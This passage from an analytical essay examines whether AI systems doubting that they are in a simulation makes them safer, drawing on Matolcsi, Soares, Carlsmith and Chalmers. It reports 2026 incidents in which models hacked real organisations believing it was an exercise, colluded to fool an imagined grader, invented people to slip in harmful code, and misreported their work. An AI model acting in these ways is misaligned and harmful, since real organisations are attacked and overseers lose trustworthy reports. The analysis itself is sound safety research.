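Matolcsi acknowledges that the AI may lose far more than one planet by sparing people. The fastest way to expand into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, so sparing people would delay the AI. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. An offer of ten planets couldn't make up for that, but three galaxies are only about one part in five billion of what the AI could reach. Even if alien civilisations are expanding too, Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most one part in a hundred million from a year's delay. Simulators who offered one part in ten million of an equally large universe would again be giving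 the AI ten times what it would lose.

The bargain protects people much less during the takeover itself. Killing many of them could improve the AI's chance of winning the whole universe, which is worth far more to it than ten planets.

In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, Soares argued that the number of simulations doesn't matter, because a million simulations that each give the AI ten planets offer it the same expected gain as one that gives it ten million. He thinks the real question is whether successful civilisations can spare enough planets. Matolcsi agrees about an AI that maximises an expected total, but would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over might respond more to the odds of being in one.

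The successful civilisations must also be willing to hand over the planets. Wei Dai doubted that people today can bind their descendants, who will no longer fear for their own lives and may have better uses for the planets. A reader answered that the AI won't know what the descendants decide either, and might give them a 50% chance of handing over the planets. In the first row of the table, this would reduce the expected gain from 2 planets to 1, which is still more than the expected loss.

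### How likely a simulation is

Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, almost none of those that survive choose to run many, or people with experiences like ours are almost certainly simulated. The argument doesn't establish which. According to *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas, 2021), Bostrom seems to give a probability of roughly one third to there being many more simulated people than unsimulated ones.

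The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to argue that we are in a simulation because there are many simulations. The first starts from the ordinary picture of the world, adds simulations run by future people, and claims that we can't tell where we are in that picture. Carlsmith thinks this fails. If all the simulated people will be squid-like creatures, anyone with human hands can tell that they aren't one of them. Simulations of the twenty-first century would also get details wrong, such as which books are on a certain shelf, so a person looking at that shelf could tell whether they were simulated.

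The other argument compares hypotheses about the whole world. Someone who believes that unsimulated people will later run many simulations should also consider similar worlds in which a simulated person sees exactly what they see. Those worlds fit the evidence equally well, and there may be little reason to think they were much less likely before considering it. Carlsmith finds this argument better, but he is wary of it because it depends on which worlds count as similar and how much weight they deserve.

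Thomas tries to reach a stronger conclusion than Bostrom's from a weaker premise. He doesn't assume that simulated people probably outnumber unsimulated ones. He shows that, under certain conditions,

$$\frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{not simulated})}\ \ge\ E[\text{ratio}\mid\text{not simulated}]$$

The ratio is the number of simulated people for each unsimulated one, counting only people to whom the world looks broadly as it does to us. The right-hand side is the average ratio someone should expect if they suppose they aren't simulated.

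Suppose Alice thinks that, if she isn't simulated, there is a 99% chance that nobody will ever run such simulations and a 1% chance that there will be 10,000 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the odds that she is simulated are at least 100 to 1, even though she assumed that simulations were unlikely.

Carlsmith objects that Thomas applies the lesson of the earlier argument at one step but not at the next. The lesson is that people shouldn't expect to be unsimulated in a world full of simulations. Suppose the 1% is instead Alice's overall probability that she lives in such a world. Nearly all of that 1% then comes from cases where she is simulated. If she assumes she isn't simulated, the chance that her world is full of simulations falls to about one in a million, and the expected ratio falls to about 0.01. Thomas's inequality still holds,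 but she is now only about 1% likely to be simulated. The mathematics doesn't determine which of these estimates she should start from.

Thomas also assumes that Alice has no other evidence about whether she is simulated. But the universe appears to be vast and mostly lifeless, and simulators would have little reason to build so much empty space when they could just make it look that way. If she knows that the space is really there, she has evidence that she isn't simulated. Thomas tentatively replies that she may not be in a position to know that it is there when appearances alone favour a simulation so strongly.

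Matolcsi's argument depends on the ratio of simulated to real takeovers. He imagines that half of all civilisations build an AI that shares their aims, and that each of those civilisations runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. A hundred civilisations then produce 50 real takeovers and 100 simulated ones, so an AI that has just taken over should think it is twice as likely to be in a simulation as in the real world.

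Soares thinks successful civilisations may be far rarer. Under the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, every chance event happens both ways in different branches of history. If humanity could have succeeded only through 75 lucky events, each with even odds, there would be about 2⁷⁵ failures for every success. Even a civilisation that spent its entire universe could then hardly buy one star for each failure. Matolcsi answers that the helpers could come from any human civilisation roughly like ours, including one that split off from our history 200 years ago. Soares agrees that branches that split off earlier had more chances to turn out differently, but points out that their survivors would have many more failed civilisations to help.

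### Whether the AI could tell

Some people at AI companies have suggested a cruder plan of training an AI in a series of ever larger simulations so that it suspects the real world is another one. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the real world is the first place the AI encounters that explains how it came to exist. Unlike a computer game, the real world contains far more computing power than the AI needs, along with physical laws and an evolved species that could have produced it.

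They add that some responses would be too hard to fake. Suppose a superhuman AI makes a stock trade, and people make a billion trades in response over the next day. The AI's operators could easily generate a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that reflect intelligent human responses to a superhuman move.

The operators could instead tamper with the AI's mind so that it remembers checking its world and finding it real. Soares suggests that an AI might defend itself by using the computing power it seems to have to factor a very large number, then relying on the factors throughout its later reasoning. If the factors were false, errors would appear everywhere. He thinks that anyone who understood an AI's mind well enough to prevent this could build one that didn't need to be fooled.

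This is a strong objection to simulations that people could run today, and Matolcsi accepts it. But the simulators he imagines would have the resources of whole galaxies. If no computer simulation were convincing enough, they could let life evolve on a physical planet under a false sky and wait for it to build an AI. That planet would contain a full explanation of the AI's origin, and every intelligent trade on its stock market would come from an intelligent trader.

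Soares also objects that even these simulators don't know which AIs arose in the branches where humanity failed, so they have to guess. If they choose among 2ᴺ plausible histories, their chance of picking any particular one is 2⁻ᴺ. An AI that looks at its own detailed history should therefore be almost certain that it is real, unless the simulators can run an astronomical number of simulations. He compares their task to guessing the positions of the particles in a gas that was once squeezed into a corner of its container. A plausible arrangement is easy to invent, but one that would return the gas to the corner if time ran backwards is very hard to find.

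Matolcsi answers that the AI is equally unsure what a real history would look like. It sees how strong gravity is and that its makers have two eyes, but it can't work out from first principles that a real world would have these features. Each detail is as surprising if the world is real as if it is simulated, so the factor of 2⁻ᴺ applies to both hypotheses and cancels. In his example, the AI's odds of being simulated stay at 2 to 1 however many details it observes.

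The cancellation depends on the AI's ignorance. If the details amounted to 100 bits and the AI could calculate that the laws of physics lead to exactly this history, the odds would shift to 2¹⁰⁰ to 2 in favour of the real world. A young AI couldn't do this, since it would have to compute billions of years of physics. Soares replies that it doesn't need this calculation, because an orderly history that began with the Big Bang is a simple explanation of what it sees, while specifying a simulation takes extra bits to identify which possible history the simulators chose. Matolcsi thinks that locating a simulated Earth takes about as many bits as locating the real one. They discussed a $100 bet on the dispute, judged by people they both trusted.

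Matolcsi's answer seems better for an AI with limited computing power, as long as the AI can't detect any mistakes in the simulators' guesses. Soares is right that simplicity could still favour the hypothesis that the AI is in the real world, but neither calculates by how much.

### Why simulators might not care about people

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a superintelligence might wonder whether beings far more powerful than its makers are simulating it. But they see no reason for it to think such beings would care how it treats humans. An alien simulator might just as easily be upset if the AI spared them. The AI would weigh these remote possibilities against the certain benefit of using its home planet's resources in the first stage of its expansion.

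*Alignment by default*, a shorter post that makes a similar case to Matolcsi's, prompted a longer argument about this. The post starts from Yudkowsky's estimate that an AI enclosing the Sun to collect its energy would lose only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income by letting sunlight reach the Earth. If the simulators' reward were worth as much as that whole income, a chance of about one in two billion of getting it would be enough reason for the AI to spare people.

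A reader objected that the AI could be in any of many other tests. Its simulators might want to know how efficiently it uses the Sun, how well it pursues its own goals, or whether it is willing to kill its creators. The author replied that few simulators would want people dead for its own sake. In most other tests, killing people would be a side effect that the AI could avoid while giving up almost nothing.

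This reply removes most of the rival tests. If simulators reward the AI in proportion to the energy it collects, the AI loses only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reward by sparing people. The third row of the table applies only to simulators who insist on killing, or to a contest in which the AI could lose the entire prize because of the smallest disadvantage. In the reader's example of such a contest, a more powerful AI tests many ways to get rid of humanity and carries out the best one.

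Matolcsi thinks the descendants of a species like ours are the most likely simulators, because they have at least as much reason to simulate Earth as any AI that destroyed its makers. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, pointed out that an AI that destroyed its makers could also run simulations, and use them to reassure its younger self that it can safely pursue its own goals. If humanity had only a small chance of winning, the AI would have far more resources for this. Matolcsi replied that the rewards take more resources than the simulations. An AI that values all planets equally won't give up several planets to gain one, whereas some people would give up many planets to save the Earth.

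*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a later version of the idea, suggests why other simulators might favour kindness. Its simulators reward strong agents for treating weaker ones well, but avoid punishing the rest too harshly, because they may be in a test themselves. If many kinds of simulators reasoned this way, the AI wouldn't need to assume that its own were human. The post also says the reward could be a googolplex times more paperclips. Rewards this large weaken the argument, because an imaginary simulator who wants people dead can promise just as much.

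### The same doubt in a well-aimed AI

The inequality can also hold for an AI with a good goal. Suppose the designers succeed in making an AI that wants people to flourish on as many planets as possible. It thinks there is a 0.5 chance that its world is real and a 0.2 chance that it is in a simulation run by aliens, who will settle flourishing people on ten real planets if it lets the aliens in its world have the Earth. Handing over the Earth gains an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2 planets and loses an expected 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 planets, as in the first row of the table. The AI therefore gives up the real Earth for people who may not exist. Like the AI that chose plan B to protect simulated humans, it knows exactly whom it should serve, but it sacrifices the people in front of it because the simulators' offer has a higher expected value.

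Designers who deliberately encourage the doubt risk this outcome. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes teaching AI systems that the world is a simulation whose purpose is to train humanity. An AI that harmed people would then expect the simulators to shut everything down, including itself. He compares this to the religious belief that a god is always watching, which he says makes people with psychopathic traits less likely to behave antisocially. He presents his proposal as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

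In Habdank's story, the simulators want humans to develop particular traits, such as resilience under adversity. An AI that would otherwise help people might withhold a cure or a labour-saving machine because an easier life could defeat the purpose of the simulation. The same belief that protects people from an indifferent AI gives a caring AI a reason to put the simulators' plans ahead of people's wishes.

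*Alignment by default* also argues that the AI should refuse to become more confident that its world is real, since a test would be designed to catch AIs that behave well only until they are confident that they aren't being tested. This would make the restraint last. But a well-aimed AI that followed the same rule could never learn that its users were real, and might keep sacrificing their interests to imaginary simulators whatever evidence they gave it.

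Protections against hostile simulators can also stop kind ones from helping. An AI that counts only gains in a universe with certain physics, or discards every hypothesis that contains a simulator, can't be bribed by aliens, but kind simulators also can't persuade it to spare people if its designers gave it the wrong goal. Kosoy's original classifier might avoid this problem because it accepted human simulators, but the classifier would have to work in an AI whose designers had already made a serious mistake elsewhere.

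Whether the doubt is worth encouraging therefore depends on how likely the designers are to succeed without it. Suppose that it would save people from 30% of badly aimed AIs and ruin the outcome with 10% of well-aimed ones. Suppose also that surviving on Earth under a badly aimed AI is a tenth as good as having a well-aimed one. If *g* is the chance that the designers aim the AI correctly, encouraging the doubt helps on balance only if

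$$(1-g)\times0.3\times0.1>g\times0.1$$

which means that *g* must be below about 23%. If the doubt ruined only 1% of the good outcomes, the limit would rise to 75%. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and designers confident enough to switch the AI on would presumably put *g* fairly high.

People may be unable to keep an AI from doubting whether it is in a simulation, even if they decide against encouraging that doubt. Matolcsi says he published his post mainly to give a future AI evidence that people would run the test. An AI successfully pointed at human values could also read the post and conclude that aliens might make a similar offer.

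## What present AI systems do when they cannot tell a test from the world

The agents in these arguments are hypothetical, and no AI system in ordinary use today takes its goal from an explicit pointer. Large language models, which produce text and increasingly operate computers, get their aims from training and from their instructions. But their situation is sometimes a little like a simulated agent's. Developers put them through many artificial scenarios before release, and a model may have to work out whether the company or server it sees is real.

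Evidence from present models gives some idea of how confident a value-pointing agent might be that its surroundings are artificial, and how much its conduct would change as a result. It can't show what a pointer would pick out in artificial or real surroundings, because these models don't have one. A model's "belief" here means what it states in its written reasoning, what researchers can read from its internal activity, or what its conduct depends on, and these don't always agree.

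### How well models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and records of past interactions from 61 datasets. The models had to say which came from tests and which from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models and humans both did better on records of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the human lead may not have lasted.

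Models also bring up testing unprompted. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus began reasoning about being tested while searching a text for information. A later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, often understood exactly what an alignment test was meant to find out.

Asking a model whether it is being tested shows only what it will say, so researchers also use linear probes. These are simple classifiers that look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates one kind of input from another. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes on pairs of prompts, one simulating normal use and the other hinting at a test. Across four model families, awareness measured this way increased with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on six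 models all scored above 0.7 at the best layer, where guessing would score 0.5.

A probe might distinguish tests from real use just because their wording tends to differ. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models from seven families, reports that the signals survived when researchers rewrote the prompts. It also argues that researchers are measuring several different things under the name "evaluation awareness". A model may distinguish tests from real use internally without mentioning the difference or acting on it.

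Training can make models mention tests more often. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported that the share of cases in which a model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. This doesn't show that the model became better at recognising tests, because a model that mentioned evaluation more often in every situation, test or not, would produce the same rise.

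Even a model that recognises tests fairly well could often be wrong in real use, where tests are rare. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests but mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. If 1,000 of a million conversations are tests, it labels 800 tests and 199,800 real conversations as tests, so more than 99% of the conversations it labels as tests are real. It could avoid most of these mistakes by allowing for how rare tests are, but a model trained mostly on artificial tasks may have little reason to think tests are rare.

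### Changing what a model believes

To find out whether a model's belief about being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change the belief without changing the task. The most recent experiment, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), uses a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour that researchers want to study. This one produces a particular marker more often when its situation looks like a test.

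When the researchers told the model in its instructions that the scenario was an evaluation, the marker became more frequent in every dataset. Telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the rate close to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment, meaning ordinary use, had a much weaker effect. The researchers point out that someone may be evaluating a deployed model. Similarly, an AI can know that it is in ordinary use without knowing whether someone is simulating it and its users.

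The marker shows how easily instructions can change the model's apparent belief, but it is an artificial behaviour that does no harm or good. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied more consequential behaviour, covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. They found causal evidence that awareness of a test made models less likely to act covertly, and that lack of awareness made them more likely to.

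Anthropic described a related experiment in the system card it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising artificial scenarios, and the model misbehaved more in some tests. The strongest interventions had the clearest effect, but Anthropic thought they probably disrupted the model's behaviour more generally. An increase in misbehaviour after such an intervention may therefore come from damage to the model as well as from a change in what it believes.

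These experiments suggest that a model tends to behave better when it thinks its behavior is being tested. Developers can then overestimate how well it will behave in real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls evaluation awareness an important limitation of its own tests for sabotage.

Those tests also show why a model's statements to users are weak evidence of what it believes. AISI looked at cases where a model continued sabotage after reasoning about it earlier in the record. In 65% of these cases, what Anthropic's Mythos Preview told users about its work didn't match its private reasoning, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models. Investigators therefore need a model's reasoning to find out whether it thought it was in a test, and even that reasoning may be incomplete.

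All of this concerns tests of good behaviour. In a test of hacking skill, a model scores well by breaking into systems, so a model that mistakes the real world for such a test has a reason to attack real systems.

### Models told that the internet was a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

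The designers had therefore given the models a false belief from the start. Anthropic says this is why the models treated the first real systems they found as part of the exercise. The three models responded differently once they saw signs that the systems were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In each, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic says in its general analysis that the models that continued after recognising a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the exercise, but its account of this incident describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. The belief in a simulation explains how these attacks began, but not why they continued after the model recognised that the systems were real.

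Claude Mythos 5 was less sure whether its environment was real. Early in its run, it reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this would not be acceptable. It then decided that someone had staged the environment, because it didn't recognise the authorities vouching for its secure connections and the computers gave the year as 2026. But the authorities were genuine and the year was correct. It went ahead, and its harmful code ran on 15 real systems. When those systems responded, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

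The date was poor evidence for a simulation, because a real computer in 2026 also shows the year as 2026. A model trained mostly on older text may treat that year as unlikely, but it would do so in real use as well as in a test. If it counts the unexpected date as evidence of a test, it will tend to mistake the real world for a test.

The third model, an internal research model, also assumed at first that the systems it reached were simulated. After breaking into one, it noticed that the system belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The model's behavior changed when its belief did, which is good evidence that the belief had been guiding it. Anthropic still thinks the model should have stopped sooner, and warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison of the models.

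In a later assessment, Anthropic recreated the incidents in simulated environments. The models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This is consistent with the belief guiding their actions. But the surroundings were in fact simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world.

The assessment also found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests for biased reasoning and recklessness. It may have come to believe it was in a simulation partly because that belief let it carry on. If so, giving it better evidence about its surroundings would help less than expected, since it might explain that evidence away too.

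### AISI's 122 runs

The next incident is harder to interpret. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. It gave them internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

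In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to support its request. A human maintainer refused the request. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant.

AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it thought it was in a fictional scenario, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent appeared to believe, wrongly, that the project was connected to its task. The agent could have made this mistake about what the exercise included whether it believed the project's maintainers were real people or fictional characters.

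Its deception doesn't settle the question either. The agent planned to time a false endorsement so that it would look independent. This makes sense as a way to fool a real person, but an agent would do the same to fool a character it expected to respond like a real person.

AISI also gives other causes. In some runs, setup mistakes led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them not to use the open internet against outsiders, and they pursued a hard goal persistently. These causes could have produced the conduct whether or not the agent believed it was in a simulation, so the incident is not an established case of a model mistaking the real world for a test.

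### The Hugging Face incident

A belief that the world was simulated explains even less of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program using one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30–40% of the programs. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

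OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to study the agents' reasoning. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, “The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra.” The investigators searched 10 to 30 transcripts for agents that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test and found none.

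In some of their reasoning, the agents treated the people outside as real. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, whom it described as a real researcher. It asked the other agents for permission, and one refused because this would be unwanted contact or social engineering. Another agent decided that the attack was malicious and did not join it. But such hesitation rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

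The evidence is good enough to show that many agents knew they were breaking the rules, but not to count how many thought they were harming a real company. METR lists twelve searches that it ran across all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and none looked specifically for agents that believed Hugging Face was simulated. METR also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes it sometimes took a long time to notice.

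The agents did have an important false belief about how the test would be marked. Within hours, they had worked out the answers the test would accept, and METR believes they could have got full marks by submitting them. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an AI examiner would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. Much of what they did next was an attempt to fool this examiner, which OpenAI hadn't included in the test.

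METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. In 97 cases, the attacking agent seemed to want information about the scoring program or access to it. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely, but they are consistent with its wider finding that agents hoped the attack would help them understand how the test was scored.

This is a modest version of the problem with imagined simulators. The agents inferred that someone was judging them, guessed what the judge would reward, and attacked a company because of that guess. This did not require them to doubt that the company was real. An agent that cares enough about satisfying a judge may harm other people even when it knows they are real.

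### Which mistake matters for a value pointer

A model can mistake a test for the real world, or the reverse. The two mistakes have very different consequences, as the table shows.

| Actual situation | The model thinks it is real | The model thinks it is a test |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Designers see roughly how it would treat real people | Designers see only how it behaves when it expects a test |
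| Real world | It treats people as real | It may harm people because it thinks nothing is at stake |

For a value-pointing scheme, mistaking a test for the real world is usually safer than the reverse. Suppose an AI has the goal of helping Alice, and its designers first test it on a simulated Alice. If the AI thinks she is the real Alice, it may waste some effort, but nobody outside the simulation is harmed, and the designers learn something useful about how it would treat the real Alice.

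Designers may learn much less from a test that the AI correctly recognises, because this evaluation awareness can hide a faulty pointer. For example, a pointer that refers to Alice when the AI expects a test, and to somebody else when it doesn't, would pass every test the AI recognised.

Mistaking the real world for a test is more dangerous because the AI is then wrong about what its actions will do to the real Alice. It may ignore her interests because it thinks she is a character, which resembles what Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's exercise. Or it may know that she is real and still try to please an imagined examiner rather than her, which resembles the agents' conduct at Hugging Face.

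Whether an AI can reasonably treat its surroundings as a test depends on the stakes as well as the odds, as it did for the agent that chose between its programmers and its simulators. Suppose a risky action is worth 1 unit in a test and would do 100 units of harm in the real world. An AI that is 95% sure it is in a test expects to gain 0.95 units and do 5 units of harm, so it should hold back. It should go ahead only if it is more than about 99% sure. This supports Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed about its environment. The model had already considered that its plan might be a real attack, and even a small doubt should have stopped it.

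But this kind of caution doesn't help if the AI is almost certain. At 99.99% confidence, the same action has an expected gain of about 1 and an expected harm of 0.01. An AI persuaded that almost every agent with its inputs is simulated could become this confident without misreading any dates. A superintelligence might tell a test from the world, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, but the models in these incidents were already capable enough to do damage and still got it wrong.

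The same mistake can also make an AI behave better. The models in the experiments did so when they suspected that their conduct was being tested, and an AI with the wrong goals might likewise spare people if it suspected that kind simulators were watching. In the hacking exercises, however, the supposed test rewarded attacks. Doubting that the world is real therefore makes an AI safer only if it also understands what its examiners want, and the Hugging Face agents were wrong even about whether they had an examiner.

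Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly listed which systems were part of the exercise would probably have prevented its incidents. A model can follow such a rule without knowing whether its surroundings are real, but the rule works only if the model tries to follow it. OpenAI clearly told the ExploitGym agents which weakness they could use, and the agents discussed that limit at length while looking for ways around it.

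## Whether there is a correct answer to what a pointer refers to

When an AI's picture of the world changes, or when it suspects that it is in a simulation, something has to determine whom "human" and "my programmers" now refer to. A developer who lists the computers an AI may attack can check each entry, because every address belongs to one machine, but there is no similar register for these words. If there is a correct answer, the AI can look for it as it would for any other fact, but otherwise somebody has to choose whom the words cover.

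The proposals disagree most about whether a pointer has a correct referent. Wentworth hopes the AI will discover the right referent, because natural latents are patterns that any good learner could find. Designers who write a physics into the goal, or who look for the user among the AI's precursors, choose a referent and then try to describe it well. Philosophers have long had the same disagreement about ordinary words.

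### What words refer to inside a simulation

In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam considered a brain that has always floated in a vat, connected to a computer that supplies all its experiences. Suppose it thinks, "I am a brain in a vat." Putnam held that a word can refer only to things with which its user has had the right kind of causal contact. This brain has had such contact with simulated brains and vats, but never with the ones in the laboratory outside. Its word "brain" therefore refers only to simulated brains. Since it isn't a simulated brain, its thought is false. Anyone who isn't in a vat would also be wrong to think it, so Putnam concluded that the thought can never be true.

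*Brains in vats, causal constraints on reference and semantic externalism* (2016) points out that the argument needs only this constraint, not a full causal theory of reference, which would also have to include an account of what kind of contact is enough. Even philosophers who think that descriptions in a speaker's mind determine reference can accept the constraint, because the descriptions may mention causes.

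If the argument carried over to AI systems, an AI could never correctly suspect that it was in a simulation. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2003) explains how such a suspicion can be correct. The brain can restate it as "my inputs come from a computation that somebody designed", which can be true because words such as "computation" mean the same inside a simulation as outside it. Simulation hypotheses about AI systems already use words of this sort.

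Chalmers accepts that many other words refer to simulated things, but he doesn't conclude that the people using them are deceived. In the film *The Matrix*, Neo lives in a simulation while his real, bald body floats elsewhere. Chalmers says Neo is correct when he thinks he has hair, because his word "hair" refers to something digital that he does have. If physicists found a layer of computation beneath quarks, there would still be chairs, just as there were after the discovery of quantum mechanics. Someone who has always lived in a detailed simulation is in the same position, except that somebody built the layer of computation on purpose.

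Chalmers answers the usual objection, that a simulated storm isn't wet, by arguing that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could turn out to be what underlies physics, no matter who built it or why. The computation does have to produce the inputs of whoever is talking about it. He later summarizes the general idea in *Précis of Reality+*: "Photons are whatever play the photon role."

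AIXI-atomic, which came to believe that a giant computer was simulating its laboratory, had the opposite kind of goal. It counted carbon atoms only if they were basic elements of the outermost universe. If its designers had defined carbon as anything that plays the carbon role, the diamonds in the laboratory would have counted, whatever they were made of. But they would then have needed a test for that role that worked on any program, and nobody has one.

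What a word refers to can also depend on its user's past. Chalmers imagines a man who was connected to a simulation only yesterday and now seems to be in a Las Vegas casino. He learned about Las Vegas in the outside world, so he is thinking of the real city and is wrong about where he is. Similarly, an AI that learned the word "human" from real people and then entered a simulated test would still use it to refer to real people. For an AI trained entirely inside a simulation, the word would refer to simulated people. The two AIs might receive exactly the same inputs, so neither could tell which referent its word had, even though there would be a correct answer for each.

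### How the kind of pointer decides the kind of failure

Designers can directly use Chalmers's distinction between two kinds of words. "Hair" and "Tucson" refer to whatever the speaker has been in contact with, while "cause", "friend", "action" and "philosopher", he suggests, keep their meaning wherever the speaker is. The table shows how this distinction applies to an AI that has spent its whole existence in a simulation.

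| Pointer | What it picks out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Human", learned from the people around the AI | The simulated people | The AI sacrifices real people for simulated ones |
| "Whoever ultimately caused my code" | The simulators | The AI serves the simulators |
| "The answer in this file" | The file inside the simulation | The simulators write the answer |
| "Diamond", meaning a lattice of fundamental carbon atoms | Nothing in the simulation | The AI ignores everything around it |

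Without the word "ultimately", the pointer in the second row would have two correct referents if Chalmers is right that events in a simulation really cause one another. A simulated Alice who types the code would cause it, and so would the simulators who run her.

A causal pointer still works after a change of physics because "cause" means the same for atoms, fields and computations. An AI that no longer models the world as atoms can still look for the cause of its code. For the same reason, it can follow the chain of causes out of a simulation, so the pointer can end up referring to the simulators. A pointer to "human" refers only to the people the AI has met, but the AI has to identify them again whenever its model changes.

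"Person" may behave differently from "human". Chalmers treats words about minds as fixed in meaning, so a simulated Alice would count as a person only if she had a mind. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024), he favours the view that a simulated brain could be conscious, but he takes seriously the view that consciousness needs particular biology, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith prefers. An AI with the goal of helping people would have to take a position on this before it knew whether a simulation contained anyone to help.

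A single word can also support two different pointers. Chalmers says that if we are actually in a simulation, hair is made of bits. But if we aren't, and we imagine a world in which we had been, the people in that world have only a digital imitation of hair. In the first use, what the word refers to in each possible world depends on what that world is like. In the second, the actual world fixes the referent, and the word refers to that same thing in every other world.

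The choice between them can change what an AI does. The AI that gave up plan A, which helped only real people, for plan B, which helped only simulated ones, let who counts as human depend on the possible world. If "human" means only the biological kind, the simulated people don't count, and the AI chooses plan A however likely the simulation is. But if the designers are in a simulation, an AI that counts only the biological kind won't care about them either. Both ways of speaking are ordinary English, so the designers can't decide which AI to build from a theory of what words mean.

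The correct referent may also be of little use. In *Illusory world skepticism*, the philosopher Susan Schneider grants that simulated things are real but imagines a superintelligence that gives its simulated world a fake history and fills it with deceptive AIs. The simulated Alice could be a real digital person whose wishes the simulators wrote. An AI that served her would be serving the right person, but the simulators would still get what they wanted.

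The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a simulation that contains only one city, so most of "humanity" wouldn't exist. David Chalmers doubts that such a simulation could stay small. If someone in the city remembers a long video call with a friend elsewhere, the simulator had to generate what the friend said, and doing this well enough may amount to simulating the friend.

### Why true sentences can't settle what words refer to

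All of this assumes that contact with the world determines what a word refers to. W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that observing how speakers use a word leaves its reference open. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one of these means pointing at all three. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and could adjust that translation to fit any of the three meanings.

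The difference between two readings of a word can affect what an AI does. Suppose an AI learns "human" from photographs and wants there to be as many humans as possible. No photograph could show whether the word means whole people or one-year stages of people. If it means whole people, the AI would prefer two people who live for 40 years each to one who lives for 80. If it means stages, the AI would value the two outcomes equally, because each contains 80 stages.

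Putnam's permutation argument goes further. Suppose the world contains only Alice and Bob, who are human, and a camera that watches Alice. We can then reinterpret every word by replacing Alice with Bob, Bob with the camera, and the camera with Alice in whatever the word refers to.

| Word | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice" | Alice | Bob |
| "The camera" | The camera | Alice |
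| "Human" | Alice and Bob | Bob and the camera |
| "Watches" | Relates the camera to Alice | Relates Alice to Bob |

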